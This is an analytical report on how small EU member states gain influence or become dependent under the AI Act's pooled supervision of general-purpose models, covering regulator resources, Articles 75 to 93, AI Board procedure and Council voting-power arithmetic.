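# Small states in shared AI supervision: influence and dependence in the EU, the African Union and ASEAN

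## Why small states share AI testing, and how to tell influence from dependence

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, splits AI supervision between the member states and the European Commission. National authorities check most AI products. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models on which many of those products run, and since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to test them and fine their providers. This is pooled supervision, in which one shared body tests or oversees models for several states, here all 27 EU members.

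Seven EU members count as small states here because they have fewer than 3 million residents: Malta, Luxembourg, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Slovenia and Lithuania. The threshold is a convention, and members with about 4 to 6 million residents, including Ireland, form a second group. Counting Ireland with the seven would complicate the comparison, because many American technology companies run their European business from there, which gives its regulator leverage that regulators in Latvia or Malta lack. Pooling AI testing could give the seven a say over tests they could hardly run at home. It could also leave them accepting results from Brussels without checking them, while larger states dominate the discussion.

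### What it takes to evaluate a model

A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and companies build it into many products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) gives models from OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral as examples. A bank's customer chatbot and a recruiter's CV filter may run on the same model. A flaw in the model can therefore surface in many products and countries at once, and an authority that looks at one product at a time may never trace it to its source. The Act adds further duties for the most capable models because of systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm across the Union.

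Model evaluation means testing a model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its provider complies with the law. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests leading models before and after their release, uses cyber ranges to study whether a model could help someone break into a company's network. Cyber ranges are mock networks where a model can attempt an attack without harming anyone. According to the institute's August 2026 job advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, current models can work through attacks of many steps and carry on for days by themselves, so the team has to keep building more realistic ranges.

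Work like this requires access to the model. Anyone with an account can question a model that is already on sale, but testing a model before release, or with its safety filters switched off, requires the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it. Testers must also design the tasks, recognise when a model failed because the test was broken rather than because it lacked the skill, and judge how far a result would apply to a real network. They need computing power to repeat each task many times, because models vary from one try to the next. If the model succeeds, a test of this kind produces a working attack, so testing also requires secure premises and vetted staff. The UK institute requires security clearance for appointment to the advertised post.

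Most AI testing is no cheaper for a small country than for a large one. A cyber range for Malta, for example, costs about as much as one for Germany.

### What small authorities have to work with

Luxembourg's government has chosen its data protection authority, the CNPD, as the country's lead authority under the AI Act. Malta gave that role to the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) in 2025. The table compares 2025 figures from CNPD's *Rapport annuel 2025* and MDIA's *Annual Report & Financial Statements* with those the UK institute publishes about itself. Resident numbers are approximate.

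| | Luxembourg: CNPD | Malta: MDIA | UK: AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 0.7 million | 0.6 million | 69 million |
| Staff | 79 | 44 | over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations |
| AI or technical staff | 7 in the division for AI, innovation and technology | about 16 in technical or specialised roles | over 100 |
| Money per year | €12.4 million for all tasks | €2.5 million for AI initiatives | £66 million |
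| Computing | €43,419 spent on new equipment, including laptops | a €1.5 million national computer, open to start-ups, researchers and public bodies | priority access to public machines worth over £1.5 billion |

The gap is wider than the table shows. Of the seven people in the CNPD's AI division, one is a data scientist and two are lawyers. Most of their colleagues work on data protection, where the authority received 846 complaints and 425 reports of data breaches in 2025. The authority's staff has since grown to about 85, according to Chronicle.lu's *Government appoints new president, commissioner of CNPD*. But that article, about a president whose term began in November 2026, still describes the authority as "expected soon" to take on its AI Act duties. Malta's sixteen or so technical staff are not all model testers either. MDIA's *Strategic Plan 2026-2030* (2026) lists six EU digital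 laws among those the authority has helped put into practice. The authority also builds the national digital identity wallet and runs robotics sessions for children at summer schools.

AI experts are hard to hire even for states with money. In the cost sheet attached to its AI Act bill, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant mise en oeuvre de certaines dispositions du règlement* (2024), the Luxembourg government warned of a severe worldwide shortage of them. It was certain that the CNPD would need more staff but could not estimate how many cases they would handle, because no reliable data existed.

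Larger members have not necessarily done more through their regulators. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, in *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board*, lists coordination, a single contact point, shared access to technical expertise and the promotion of AI among the tasks of the country's new AI office, but not model testing. Sweden, with more than 10 million residents, proposed an extra 1 million kronor (about €108,000) for its privacy authority, according to MLex's *Sweden's privacy watchdog to see budget increase for AI Act duties*. That would pay for roughly one specialist on the UK institute's salary scale of £65,000 to £145,000.

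The AI Act reserves supervision of general-purpose models for the Commission, so no national regulator has to keep a team that can test them. The small national budgets are therefore partly a result of pooled supervision. They indicate fairly well how closely Luxembourg or Malta could check the Commission's work today, but they are poor evidence of what either would have built on its own.

The UK's £66 million comes to a little under £1 per resident. At the same rate, a state of two million people would have about £1.9 million a year. That would pay for perhaps fifteen specialists in the middle of the institute's salary scale, with nothing left for computing. All seven small states, with about 10.5 million residents in total, would raise about £10 million. Small states pay more per head for their regulators than large ones (the CNPD's budget is about €18 per resident of Luxembourg), but matching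 the UK institute would cost Luxembourg around six times that budget. The institute calls itself the largest and best-funded team of its kind in the world, so this is a demanding comparison. A handful of people could still do useful narrow work, such as testing how a model behaves in Estonian or Maltese.

Small authorities have begun to share some of the work with each other. In 2025 the MDIA signed a memorandum with Cyprus's Digital Security Authority that covers the exchange of information on AI. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, reports that it and the MDIA joined counterparts from across the EU at a meeting in Rome on common tools and methods for evaluating AI systems. This cooperation is a start on evaluating products, but it does not give any of the authorities early access to new models.

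### The EU bodies and their dates

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It also maintains the Union's scientific capacity for evaluating AI, according to the OECD's entry *EU AI Office* (2026). The AI Board is an advisory body with one representative from each member state. The Scientific Panel's sixty independent experts, in post since June 2026, advise the AI Office and national authorities that ask for help. Market surveillance authorities are the national regulators that check AI systems on their own country's market.

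The Commission set up the AI Office on 24 January 2024, before the Act was in force. Duties for companies that provide general-purpose models began in August 2025, according to Mondaq's *AI Act and Data Act*, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Malta could also use its national enforcement powers from 2 August 2026, according to MDIA's *Artificial Intelligence*. The IDPC (2026) told the Maltese public in July that the rules for standalone high-risk systems, which include many AI tools for employment and education, have been postponed to 2 December 2027.

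Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. Marcelin found only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026, so many larger states were late too. Malta, the smallest member, says it was the first to publish national legislation fully implementing the Act. Being small evidently does not stop a government from legislating quickly. The AI Office's powers over models were four months old by December 2026, too short a record to judge by results alone.

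### Voice, dependence and five questions

Voice is a state's ability to change what the AI Office tests, how it tests, or what it concludes and does. Dependence is reliance on another body's assessment without being able to check, contest or replace it. A state can have both if it wins arguments about test methods but has no means of checking the results, and it can have neither if it has no say but keeps a good laboratory of its own. Luxembourg can rely on the AI Office's findings without being dependent, much as a hospital relies on an outside laboratory, so long as it can query a result or get a test done elsewhere.

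Suppose Latvian officials suspect that a popular model refuses dangerous requests in English but answers them in Latvian. The answers to five questions then show how much influence Latvia has and how much it depends on others.

1. Can the state get a model evaluated? Latvia needs a way to put the model on the AI Office's agenda, whether through a formal request or by persuading the people who plan the tests.
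2. Can it shape the method? Tests in English would miss the problem entirely. Someone has to add Latvian prompts, and find Latvian speakers to judge the answers, before the testing starts.
3. Can it see the results? A statement that the model passed would tell Riga very little. The prompts, the answers and the failure rates would let officials check the work.
4. Can it contest the conclusion? The AI Office might confirm the flaw and still decide that a problem confined to a language with fewer than two million speakers is no risk to the Union as a whole. Latvia then needs a route by which an objection obliges somebody to answer it.
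5. Can it act alone if it disagrees? That could mean restricting the model at home, or it could mean something more modest, like commissioning a second test.

The first two questions show whether a state has a say before and during an evaluation, and the fourth shows whether it has one afterwards. Access to results and the freedom to act alone mainly concern dependence, though a state that cannot see the results will also struggle to contest them.

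The answer to each question depends on both what the rules allow and what the state has the staff to do. A right to inspect thousands of test transcripts is worth much less to an authority with one data scientist than to a government with a testing team. Taking part in joint bodies also takes staff time, and a small authority has less of it. In data protection, where the EU's national regulators meet in a common board, the CNPD counted 12 plenary meetings, 154 working-group meetings and 13 task-force meetings in 2025.

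Voice is also hard to measure. If Latvia asks for Latvian prompts and the AI Office includes them, that looks like influence, but the office may have planned to include them anyway. A state that never objects may be content, or may have nobody free to read the documents. The best evidence would be a draft test plan, a state's comment on it and a changed final version. Governments and the Commission seldom publish all three, so most of the available evidence is indirect.

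### The baseline: what a small state would have without the pool

Whether the EU arrangement looks like a gain depends heavily on what it is compared with. Without a pool, a small state would have to rely on AI companies' reports about their own models and on a foreign institute. The companies choose the tests and decide what to publish, and a ministry in Ljubljana cannot make them run another test. The UK institute says that it informs "allied governments" as well as its own. This could be valuable, but a government that receives information as a favour has no claim to more of it, and the institute would not have to add Slovenian to a test if Slovenia asked.

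Without a pool, the answer to the first four questions is close to no. The fifth differs because a state outside any pool would keep more legal freedom to restrict a model at home. But it would have to use that freedom with little evidence, and against a company that could drop a market of half a million people with little loss. Almost any pool, even one that only sends its members a two-page summary, is better than this.

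If the pool is compared instead with a well-funded national institute, the conclusion reverses, because a state that could run its own tests would give up control by handing them to Brussels. Germany and France could realistically run their own, whereas Slovenia and Malta mostly could not, given the sums above. Joining the pool is therefore not a loss of sovereignty for these smaller states, because they never had that control.

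A third comparison is between a small state and the other members of its pool. A small state can gain from pooling and still fall behind them. Suppose every government receives the same evaluation report, but one large member also employs thirty people who can rerun the tests. Both the small state and the large member know more than before, but only the large member can check the results and tell the AI Office about any errors.

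The fairest way to judge whether small states are better off in a pool is to compare membership with having no pool, because that is what most of them would otherwise face. But this is a low bar, and clearing it shows little about how much say they have. Comparing them with larger members is a better test of that. The UK institute also works alongside the EU pool, and a small state on good terms with it may get a second opinion on the AI Office's findings, though only for the models and on the terms the institute chooses.

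## What the law lets a member state do when a model is evaluated

In an invented case, security staff at a heating company in Tartu notice that a public chatbot will explain, step by step, how to break into the controllers that run the city's district heating. They tell Estonia's market surveillance authority, whose officials suspect that the flaw lies in the general-purpose model underneath the chatbot. The officials can question the chatbot like any other customer, but in this example they have no laboratory and no access to the model itself.

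Member states' options depend on the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and rewrote the Act's rules on who supervises certain AI products. The articles on supervising models and on the AI Board's structure and tasks have not changed since 2024.

### Who supervises the model and who supervises the chatbot

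Article 88 of the Act reserves enforcement powers over the model for the Commission, so Estonian officials cannot use the Act to fine the company, make it hand over documents about the model or take the model off the market.

Under the amended rules on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, who supervises the chatbot's provider depends on who made the chatbot and the model behind it. If one company, or two companies in the same group, made both, the AI Office alone supervises the provider. The AI Office also has sole charge of AI systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU regulates under its Digital Services Act. But if a Tallinn software firm built the chatbot on an unrelated company's model, the Estonian authority supervises the firm.

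The 2024 text already let the AI Office supervise chatbots made by the provider of the underlying model. The Omnibus made that power exclusive, extended it to other companies in the provider's group, and added the provision on platforms. National authorities still supervise some systems even when the model's provider built them, including medical devices and other products covered by EU safety law, safety systems for critical infrastructure, and systems for the courts. They also supervise most deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their own work. If a hospital in Tartu used such a chatbot to answer patients, Estonian officials could examine how the hospital used it, but only the AI Office could examine the company that made it.

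Providers of high-risk systems normally report serious incidents to the authority of the country where the incident happened. Under the Omnibus, reports about high-risk systems supervised by the AI Office go to the AI Office instead, which passes the relevant information to the state where the provider or its legal representative has its seat. That state also receives a copy of the AI Office's information requests to the company and advance notice of inspections. For many American companies, that state would be Ireland. If one of their systems were involved in a serious incident in Estonia, the AI Office would have to inform Ireland but would have no matching duty to inform Estonia.

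### Four ways to ask

Estonia has four routes to the AI Office, and they differ in what each obliges the office to do.

| What Estonia wants | Rule | Time limit for the AI Office | What the AI Office owes in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| An investigation of the model | Article 88(2) | none | nothing specified |
| An investigation of a chatbot from the model's own provider, or one on a very large platform | Article 75(2a) | four months | a decision to act or reasons for not acting, then news of major steps and the outcome |
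| Model information that officials need to finish investigating a high-risk product | Article 75(3) | 30 days | the information that the AI Office considers relevant |
| A check of a general-purpose chatbot that people can use directly for a high-risk purpose | Article 75(2) | none | cooperation on an evaluation |

The 30-day route is the closest Estonia comes to a right to demand something. Once its officials have made every appropriate effort to get the information themselves, the AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant. But the route covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed rules for these do not apply until December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Until these rules apply, the strongest right in the table has almost nothing to cover. Checks of general-purpose chatbots are limited in much the same way.

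If the same company made the model and the chatbot, Estonia can ask the AI Office to investigate. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and answer within four months, but it does not have to investigate. Estonia must send the request through its single contact point and identify the company, the facts and the provisions the company has allegedly infringed.

That last requirement is hard to meet here, because the Act places few duties on an ordinary chatbot, mainly to let people know they are talking to a machine, and a chatbot can give dangerous instructions without breaching them. The duty that fits best, to assess and reduce systemic risks, falls on the company as the provider of a model. Estonia could argue that a breach of this duty counts too, because Article 75 refers to any infringement of the Act by the chatbot's provider. The AI Office could reply that the article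 concerns only systems, and the wording allows either reading.

The officials would use Article 88 for the model itself, which lets them ask the Commission to use its powers where this is necessary and proportionate to help them with their own tasks. The Commission has no deadline and need not explain a refusal. Estonia therefore has firmer procedural rights over the chatbot than over the model inside it, although its officials are worried about the model. It would be sensible to send both requests together, with the same chat transcripts attached.

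Under the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), a company that builds on somebody else's model can complain that the model's provider has broken its duties. The Tallinn firm, if there is one, could therefore file its own complaint. A complaint from a paying customer with technical logs might give the AI Office more evidence than a letter from a regulator that has only seen the chatbot's answers.

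### From a request to a test

If the AI Office took the case seriously, it would probably begin by talking to the company. The European Commission describes such "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice, with formal powers for when talking is not enough. Dialogue may well be the quickest way to get a model fixed. But the Act does not give member states a place in these talks, and the duty to consult the Board applies to formal evaluations. If the company quietly fixed the model after two calls with the AI Office, Estonian officials would find that the chatbot now refused the question about heating controllers, but they would not learn what else the company had tested or found.

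If the talks fail, the Commission can send a formal request for information under Article 91. The request can cover the technical documentation that providers have to keep and any further information the Commission needs to check compliance. Member states cannot trigger such a request. The Scientific Panel can ask for one under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) if a third of its members (20 of 60) agree, but the AI Office can refuse. If the AI Office agrees, only the lead expert and up to two colleagues can see the information, for a limited time. The AI Office regularly reports to the Board on the panel's requests and its decisions on them, so Estonia would learn that a request existed but would not receive the documents.

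The panel can also issue a qualified alert under *Article 90* when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the criteria for a model with systemic risk. Estonia cannot issue an alert itself, but its officials could give their evidence to panel members, who can start work on an alert on their own initiative. A majority of the panel has to support it. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so even an Estonian expert would have no duty to act for the Estonian government. A flaw that endangered heating plants across northern Europe would probably count as a risk at Union level, but one that appeared only in conversations in Estonian might not.

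The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert, starting when it has all the information it asks for. It must inform the Board before it acts on an alert, but the rules contain no similar duty when it closes one without acting, which is when a worried state would most want to know.

The European Commission's *Article 92* governs the test. The AI Office may evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance with the Act if the documents did not settle the matter, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert. The Commission can demand access to the model through the interface that software developers use or other technical means, or access to the source code. It can appoint outside experts, including members of the Scientific Panel, to run the tests.

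The AI Office must consult the Board before it evaluates a model. In ordinary legal use, this means asking for the Board's view and considering it before deciding, but the AI Office still makes the decision. The article does not specify what the Board must receive or how long it has to respond, and it does not require the AI Office to explain why it rejected a suggestion. The AI Office might satisfy the article by sending either a full test plan or a short notice that it intends to test a certain model. With a full plan, Estonia could ask for test questions in Estonian and Russian about heating controllers. A short notice would give it very little to comment on.

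Estonia has no right to see the results in detail. No article entitles a member state to the source code, the test transcripts, the failure rates or the company's internal safety documents. The AI Office may choose to share some of this with the Board, whose members have to keep it confidential. The Office would have good reason to withhold some of it, because the transcripts in this case would contain working instructions for attacking a heating plant.

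The officials might see more if the AI Office investigated the chatbot. The Omnibus lets the AI Office appoint experts and investigators from national authorities, if those authorities agree, and requires it to share the results of this monitoring with the relevant national authorities. An Estonian official who joined such a team could learn a great deal about how the AI Office works, but the Estonian authority would have to do without them while they were away.

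### What Estonia can do on the AI Board

Estonia gives its views on a model through the Board. Each state's representative serves for three years and can serve a second term, according to the European Commission's *Article 65*. Under Article 66, the Board helps national authorities coordinate and share expertise, and it advises on how to apply the Act, including how to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can issue opinions and recommendations without a request from the Commission. It also gives the Commission its opinion on qualified alerts and collects member states' views on them. The Board gathers national experience with products that contain general-purpose models, which would include Estonia's experience with the heating chatbot.

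The AI Office does not vote on the Board, but it runs much of the Board's work. Under the rules of procedure that the European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) adopted in September 2024, the AI Office convenes the meetings, drafts the agenda in consultation with the chair, writes the minutes under the chair's responsibility and chairs all the sub-groups, though members may elect a co-chair. The rules required the Board to amend them by 1 January 2026 to settle how it picks its chair, and to begin a review two years after their adoption. These details come from the 2024 text, and any later version takes precedence.

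Any member can suggest an agenda item. If three states make a reasoned request for an item, the AI Office "should" add it, so Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania could raise the heating chatbot without help from a large state. "Should" is weaker than "shall", which the rules use for firm duties, but members can also change the agenda at the start of a meeting. Getting the Board to meet is harder, because the rules guarantee only two meetings a year and a state that wants an extra one needs the support of the chair or a majority of members.

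Papers arrive seven days before a meeting, or three days in urgent cases if the chair agrees. This gives a small authority little time to read a technical test plan, consult the cyber agency and the energy regulator, and draft a comment.

Written votes are riskier for an authority with few staff. The Board can adopt an opinion by email, with as little as five working days to vote, and a state that does not reply counts as agreeing. Since an opinion needs only a simple majority, it could in theory pass because 14 states did not reply, even if the other 13 objected. Members may get at least 14 days to comment on the draft beforehand, but only "where appropriate". A majority of members can stop a written vote and force a discussion at a meeting.

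Travel is another small cost. The Commission pays for it only in exceptional cases, for one person per state, on written request and if the budget allows. Delegates can often attend online, so travel costs alone would seldom keep Estonia out of a discussion.

Some of the rules help small states. Estonia's vote on the Board counts as much as Germany's, and any member can demand a formal vote instead of letting the chair declare a consensus. The AI Office can limit delegations to two people at physical meetings, and the rules cap them at four for online ones, so a large state cannot fill a meeting with its own specialists. But the Board only advises, so even a unanimous vote cannot oblige the AI Office to test a model or add a question to a test.

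### The vote on how evaluations work

Member states have a binding vote on the rules for evaluations, well before any particular model is evaluated. Article 92 requires the Commission to adopt implementing acts, which are detailed rules under an existing law, setting out the arrangements and conditions for evaluations. These must cover how the AI Office selects and involves independent experts. A committee of member state representatives votes on the drafts under the EU's examination procedure. The AI Act's committee had already given its opinion on the 2025 rules for the Scientific Panel.

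The committee decides by qualified majority, which takes population into account. If a qualified majority supports a draft, the Commission must adopt it. If a qualified majority opposes the draft, the Commission cannot adopt it unless it changes the text or wins in an appeal committee. When neither side has enough votes, the Commission can usually adopt the draft, but not if a simple majority of states objects.

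This vote matters more to Estonia than any single consultation. Estonia could press for a rule that evaluations cover all 24 official EU languages where language affects the risk, or that the Board receives the test plan two weeks in advance. The states vote only on general arrangements, not on individual tests, but once in the implementing act, either rule would apply to every later evaluation, including those in which Estonian officials had no time to take part. However, the Commission writes the drafts, so a small state needs allies to change one.

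The Omnibus removed another possible vote of this kind. The 2024 text allowed the Commission to approve a code of practice for general-purpose models by implementing act, which would have put the code to a binding vote in the committee. These codes describe how companies can meet their duties, including the duty to test their own models. The Commission now assesses the codes itself and must take utmost account of the Board's opinion, which is only advisory. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that codes don't need formal approval because their legal effect is limited.

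### Borrowing experts from the panel

Article 69 allows member states to call on the Scientific Panel's experts for help with their own enforcement work. A member state must give the purpose of its request and show why the help is necessary and proportionate. The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request and must give reasons if it refuses. It considers how busy the panel is and the need for all member states to have effective access to experts. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission appoints a lead expert and two colleagues.

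Three specialists could help Estonian officials work out whether the chatbot's dangerous answers come from the Tallinn firm's own software or from the model. But national authorities can request help only for market surveillance, and supervising general-purpose models is the Commission's job. On the most natural reading, Estonia could not borrow panel experts to recheck the AI Office's evaluation of the model. Even if that reading is wrong, the AI Office would decide whether to lend experts to check its own work.

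States may also have to pay. The Omnibus set the fee at the rate the Commission pays the experts. The 2024 version had told the Commission to consider effective access for all member states when setting fees, but the new wording on fees omits this and gives small states no discount. Most authorities could probably afford a few days of advice, but months of testing would strain a small regulator's budget, such as Malta's or Luxembourg's, far more than a large state's.

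### If Estonia disagrees with the result

After an evaluation, the Commission may ask the company to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The company can also offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. The European Commission's *Article 93* gives member states no part in these decisions. If a qualified alert started the case, the AI Office must inform the Board of the measures. The company has a right to be heard under Article 94, but a state that asked for the evaluation has no equivalent right.

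The AI Office has a slightly greater duty to Estonia in the case of the chatbot. It must notify the Estonian authority before it restricts or withdraws a chatbot there, but the AI Act does not give the authority a veto.

Estonia could ask the Court of Justice to annul a Commission decision, and under the EU treaties, as a member state, it would not have to show that the decision affects it directly. It could also sue over a failure to act, but only where the law obliges the Commission to act, and most of the powers described here are optional. Judges would examine whether the Commission followed the law and whether it made an obvious error. They would not rerun the tests, so Estonia would need technical evidence from somewhere else.

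Estonia could also act alone, within limits. If the Tallinn firm built the chatbot and did not fix a breach of the Act, the Estonian authority could restrict the product in Estonia. It would have to inform the Commission and the other member states, any of which could object, and the Commission could then rule that Estonia must lift the restriction. The authority has no such power under the Act over a chatbot from the model's own provider. Officials could still tell ministries not to use that chatbot, warn the public, or pay a university to test what any customer can access.

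A member state can also use other laws, such as privacy law, which the AI Act leaves intact. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to stop ChatGPT from operating in the country for about four weeks. But privacy law is poorly suited to a chatbot that explains how to attack a heating plant, because the danger has little to do with personal data.

### The case for central enforcement and the case against

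The case for central supervision is strongest for models. One evaluation can serve 27 countries, while 27 separate ones would repeat the same work and might reach conflicting conclusions. Marcelin reports that researchers see a risk of uneven enforcement in the parts of the Act that remain with national authorities. The Omnibus also cites the reach of these systems and the harm they could do. When the AI Office investigates a chatbot, it can enter business premises in the EU, seal records and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. A company in California is more likely to take such measures seriously when they come from Brussels than when they come from a country of 1.4 million people.

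Central supervision also lets other member states benefit when a small state notices a problem. If Estonia's complaint leads to a safer model, users in Portugal are safer too, and Estonia does not have to pay for the testing.

Critics can point to the AI Office's position inside the Commission, a political body that also promotes Europe's AI industry. According to a Council of the EU working paper from the Omnibus negotiations, the office has the powers of a market surveillance authority but is not one, so it does not have to meet the same independence requirements. This settles the legal point but does little to reassure a government that fears the Commission might treat a company leniently for reasons of trade or industrial policy. Moving the work to a separate agency, which the paper described as unnecessary, would have addressed that concern more directly.

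The AI Office also has wide discretion. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* reported that an earlier draft obliged the office to open proceedings when it had a reasonable suspicion, and that the Cypriot presidency of the Council replaced this obligation with an option. The final law kept the option. Cyprus is one of the seven small states, although a presidency is supposed to broker a text that the whole Council can accept. Some discretion is sensible, because an office that had to pursue every plausible suspicion could spend its time on minor cases. The law also promises the office "adequate resources" but names no sum. If the office is short of staff, it will have to choose among requests, and it could easily give a problem in a small market low priority.

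Much of this matters more for chatbots than for models. Estonia could hardly have tested the models itself, so it gave up little when the Commission took charge of them. But a few officials who speak Estonian can find out a lot about a chatbot with ordinary accounts and a list of careful questions, and they may notice a local problem before anyone in Brussels does. The Omnibus took enforcement against many of the most widely used chatbots away from national authorities. If the AI Office answers after four months that it will not act, neither Estonia's authority nor any other national authority can take up the case against the provider under the Act.

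## What voting arithmetic and small-state theory predict

EU member states vote on model supervision in two bodies. The AI Board, which only advises, gives each state one vote. The Artificial Intelligence Committee votes on the Commission's draft rules and takes population into account.

The committee has already voted on how evaluations work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, lets the Commission demand as much access to a model as the company's own employees have. The Commission records that the text matches the committee's opinion, so a qualified majority voted for it or, if the vote was in writing, let it pass. The chapter on evaluations gives member states and the Board no role. It does not mention languages, so it does not require tests to cover every official language. Estonia may have wanted such a rule, but it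 may never have asked for one.

### What the seven can pass or block

The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) gives the population figures for votes in 2026, using Eurostat data. The seven small states have 2.3% of the EU's 452 million residents. The second group, Denmark, Finland, Slovakia, Ireland and Croatia, adds 26.4 million, bringing the twelve states' share to 8.2%.

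| | Board opinion | Qualified majority in the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to reach it | 14 states | 15 states with 65% of the population |
| Needed to prevent it | 14 states | 13 states, or at least 4 states with more than 35% of the population |
| The seven alone | 7 states short of either | to reach it, 8 states and 62.7% of the population short; to prevent it, 6 states short |
| The seven with the second group | 2 states short of either | to reach it, 3 states and 56.8% of the population short; to prevent it, 1 state short |

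On the Board, the twelve could adopt an opinion with the support of Austria and Bulgaria, although the fourteen would represent under 12% of the EU's population. In the committee, the twelve would need at least four more states to reach a qualified majority, and the only four with enough people are Germany, France, Italy and Spain. Blocking a qualified majority is much easier, since the twelve and Bulgaria could do it with less than 10% of the population.

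A few small states can also complete a blocking group led by large ones. Germany and France have 33.6% of the population, slightly too little to prevent a qualified majority. If Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania join them, the other 22 states fall 2,426 people short of the 65% they need. The group needs all three Baltic states, but Germany and France could replace them with Belgium and any fourth state. The 2,426-person margin may disappear when new population figures apply in January 2027. Some of the smallest members have the fastest population growth, according to Euronews' *Where is the EU's population growing the most* (2026), but this hardly affects the other results.

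### How much a vote is worth

A state's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power, so political scientists use voting power indices, which measure how often a member's vote would change the result. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) uses the Shapley–Shubik index, which considers every possible order in which the members could join a coalition. In each order, the pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the threshold. A member's index is the share of orders in which it is pivotal.

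Suppose that A has four votes, B has two and C has one. They can line up in six orders, and the table gives the pivotal member in each.

| Order of joining | 5 votes needed | 6 votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B | B |
| A, C, B | C | B |
| B, A, C | A | A |
| B, C, A | A | A |
| C, A, B | A | B |
| C, B, A | A | A |

Suppose A has four votes, B has two and C has one. If a decision needs five votes, A has two-thirds of the power, and B and C have a sixth each, even though B has twice as many votes as C. If it needs six, A and B have half the power each and C has none.

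Between 1958 and 1972, Luxembourg's vote could never decide whether a Commission proposal passed in the Council. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg could make the difference only if the other states cast exactly 11 votes in favour, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes.

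The Banzhaf index counts coalitions instead of orders. It takes the number of coalitions whose success depends on a given state and divides it by the total of these counts for all states (Kirsch, Słomczyński and colleagues, 2018, *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit*). In the example with a threshold of five, A is decisive in three coalitions and B and C in one each, which gives 60%, 20% and 20%. The two indices differ because Banzhaf treats each vote as a separate coin toss, while Shapley–Shubik allows for proposals that most states like or dislike together. Petróczy and Csató consider the Shapley–Shubik assumption more realistic for EU governments.

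| | Germany | Malta | The seven small states, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, 2026 | 18.5% | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Votes on the Board | 3.7% | 3.7% | 25.9% |
| Qualified majority, Shapley–Shubik (2022 populations) | 17.87% | 0.83% | 6.85% |
| Qualified majority, Banzhaf (older populations, without the UK) | 11.89% | 1.71% | 12.88% |

Even under qualified majority, Malta has far more power than its population would give it. But Germany has 7 to 21 times as much power as Malta, depending on the index, whereas on the Board they are equal. The last column adds up the states' separate figures and does not measure what the seven could do as a bloc.

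A state's voting power can also change when its own vote stays the same. After Brexit, every remaining member had a larger share of the EU's population, yet Kirsch and colleagues found that all seven small states lost power on the Banzhaf index. Malta's fell by about 4%. The number of states needed to pass a proposal had dropped from 16 to 15, so large states needed fewer small partners. In 2023, a Franco-German working group proposed a change in the opposite direction, to 60% of states and 60% of the population. Petróczy and Csató found that this would strongly favour small countries. Any such change would automatically apply to the AI committee, because its voting rule comes from the EU treaties.

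An equal vote on the Board can give a small state less influence than an unequal vote in the committee, because the AI Office can ignore the Board. On the Shapley–Shubik index, Malta is pivotal 3.7% of the time on the Board and 0.83% of the time under qualified majority. If a Board opinion changes what the AI Office does in one case out of ten, Malta's Board vote changes the outcome 0.37% of the time, less than half as often as its vote under a binding qualified majority. The two votes give Malta equal influence only if the AI Office changes course in about 22% of cases. Germany would have more influence through the binding vote even if the AI Office followed every Board opinion.

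This sum treats decisions in the two bodies as equally important and assumes that a committee vote is final, which is often untrue.

### When the committee reaches no majority

A law fails in the Council if too few states support it, but the Commission can often adopt a draft that lacks enough support in the committee. Under *Regulation (EU) No 182/2011* (2011), the committee gives "no opinion" when neither side has a qualified majority, and the Commission may then adopt the draft unless at least 14 states voted against it. *Article 98* (2024) of the AI Act applies this procedure without adding a stricter rule.

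Petróczy and Csató calculated that only 13.2% of all possible groups of states form a qualified majority. If every state votes yes or no, another 13.2% of possible splits produce a qualified majority against, and the remaining 73.6% produce no opinion. Governments agree far more often than they would if they voted at random, so these percentages don't forecast actual votes, but they give a sense of how much room the rule leaves the Commission.

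If the Commission wants to adopt its draft, the first vote can normally stop it only when at least 14 states vote against. Population doesn't affect that threshold, because any qualified majority against the draft includes at least 15 states. Malta's "no" therefore counts as much as Germany's, as it would on the Board, but here it has legal force. Abstentions don't count towards the 14, so a small state that wants to help stop a draft has to vote against it.

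The appeal committee, where the member states vote again, restores the advantage of large states. The Commission can send it a draft that 14 states have opposed, and only a qualified majority against the draft can stop it there. The 14 smallest states could therefore win the first vote and lose on appeal. But an appeal delays the Commission, since the committee normally meets between two and six weeks after the referral and has two months to give its opinion, so the Commission may prefer to offer the 14 states a compromise.

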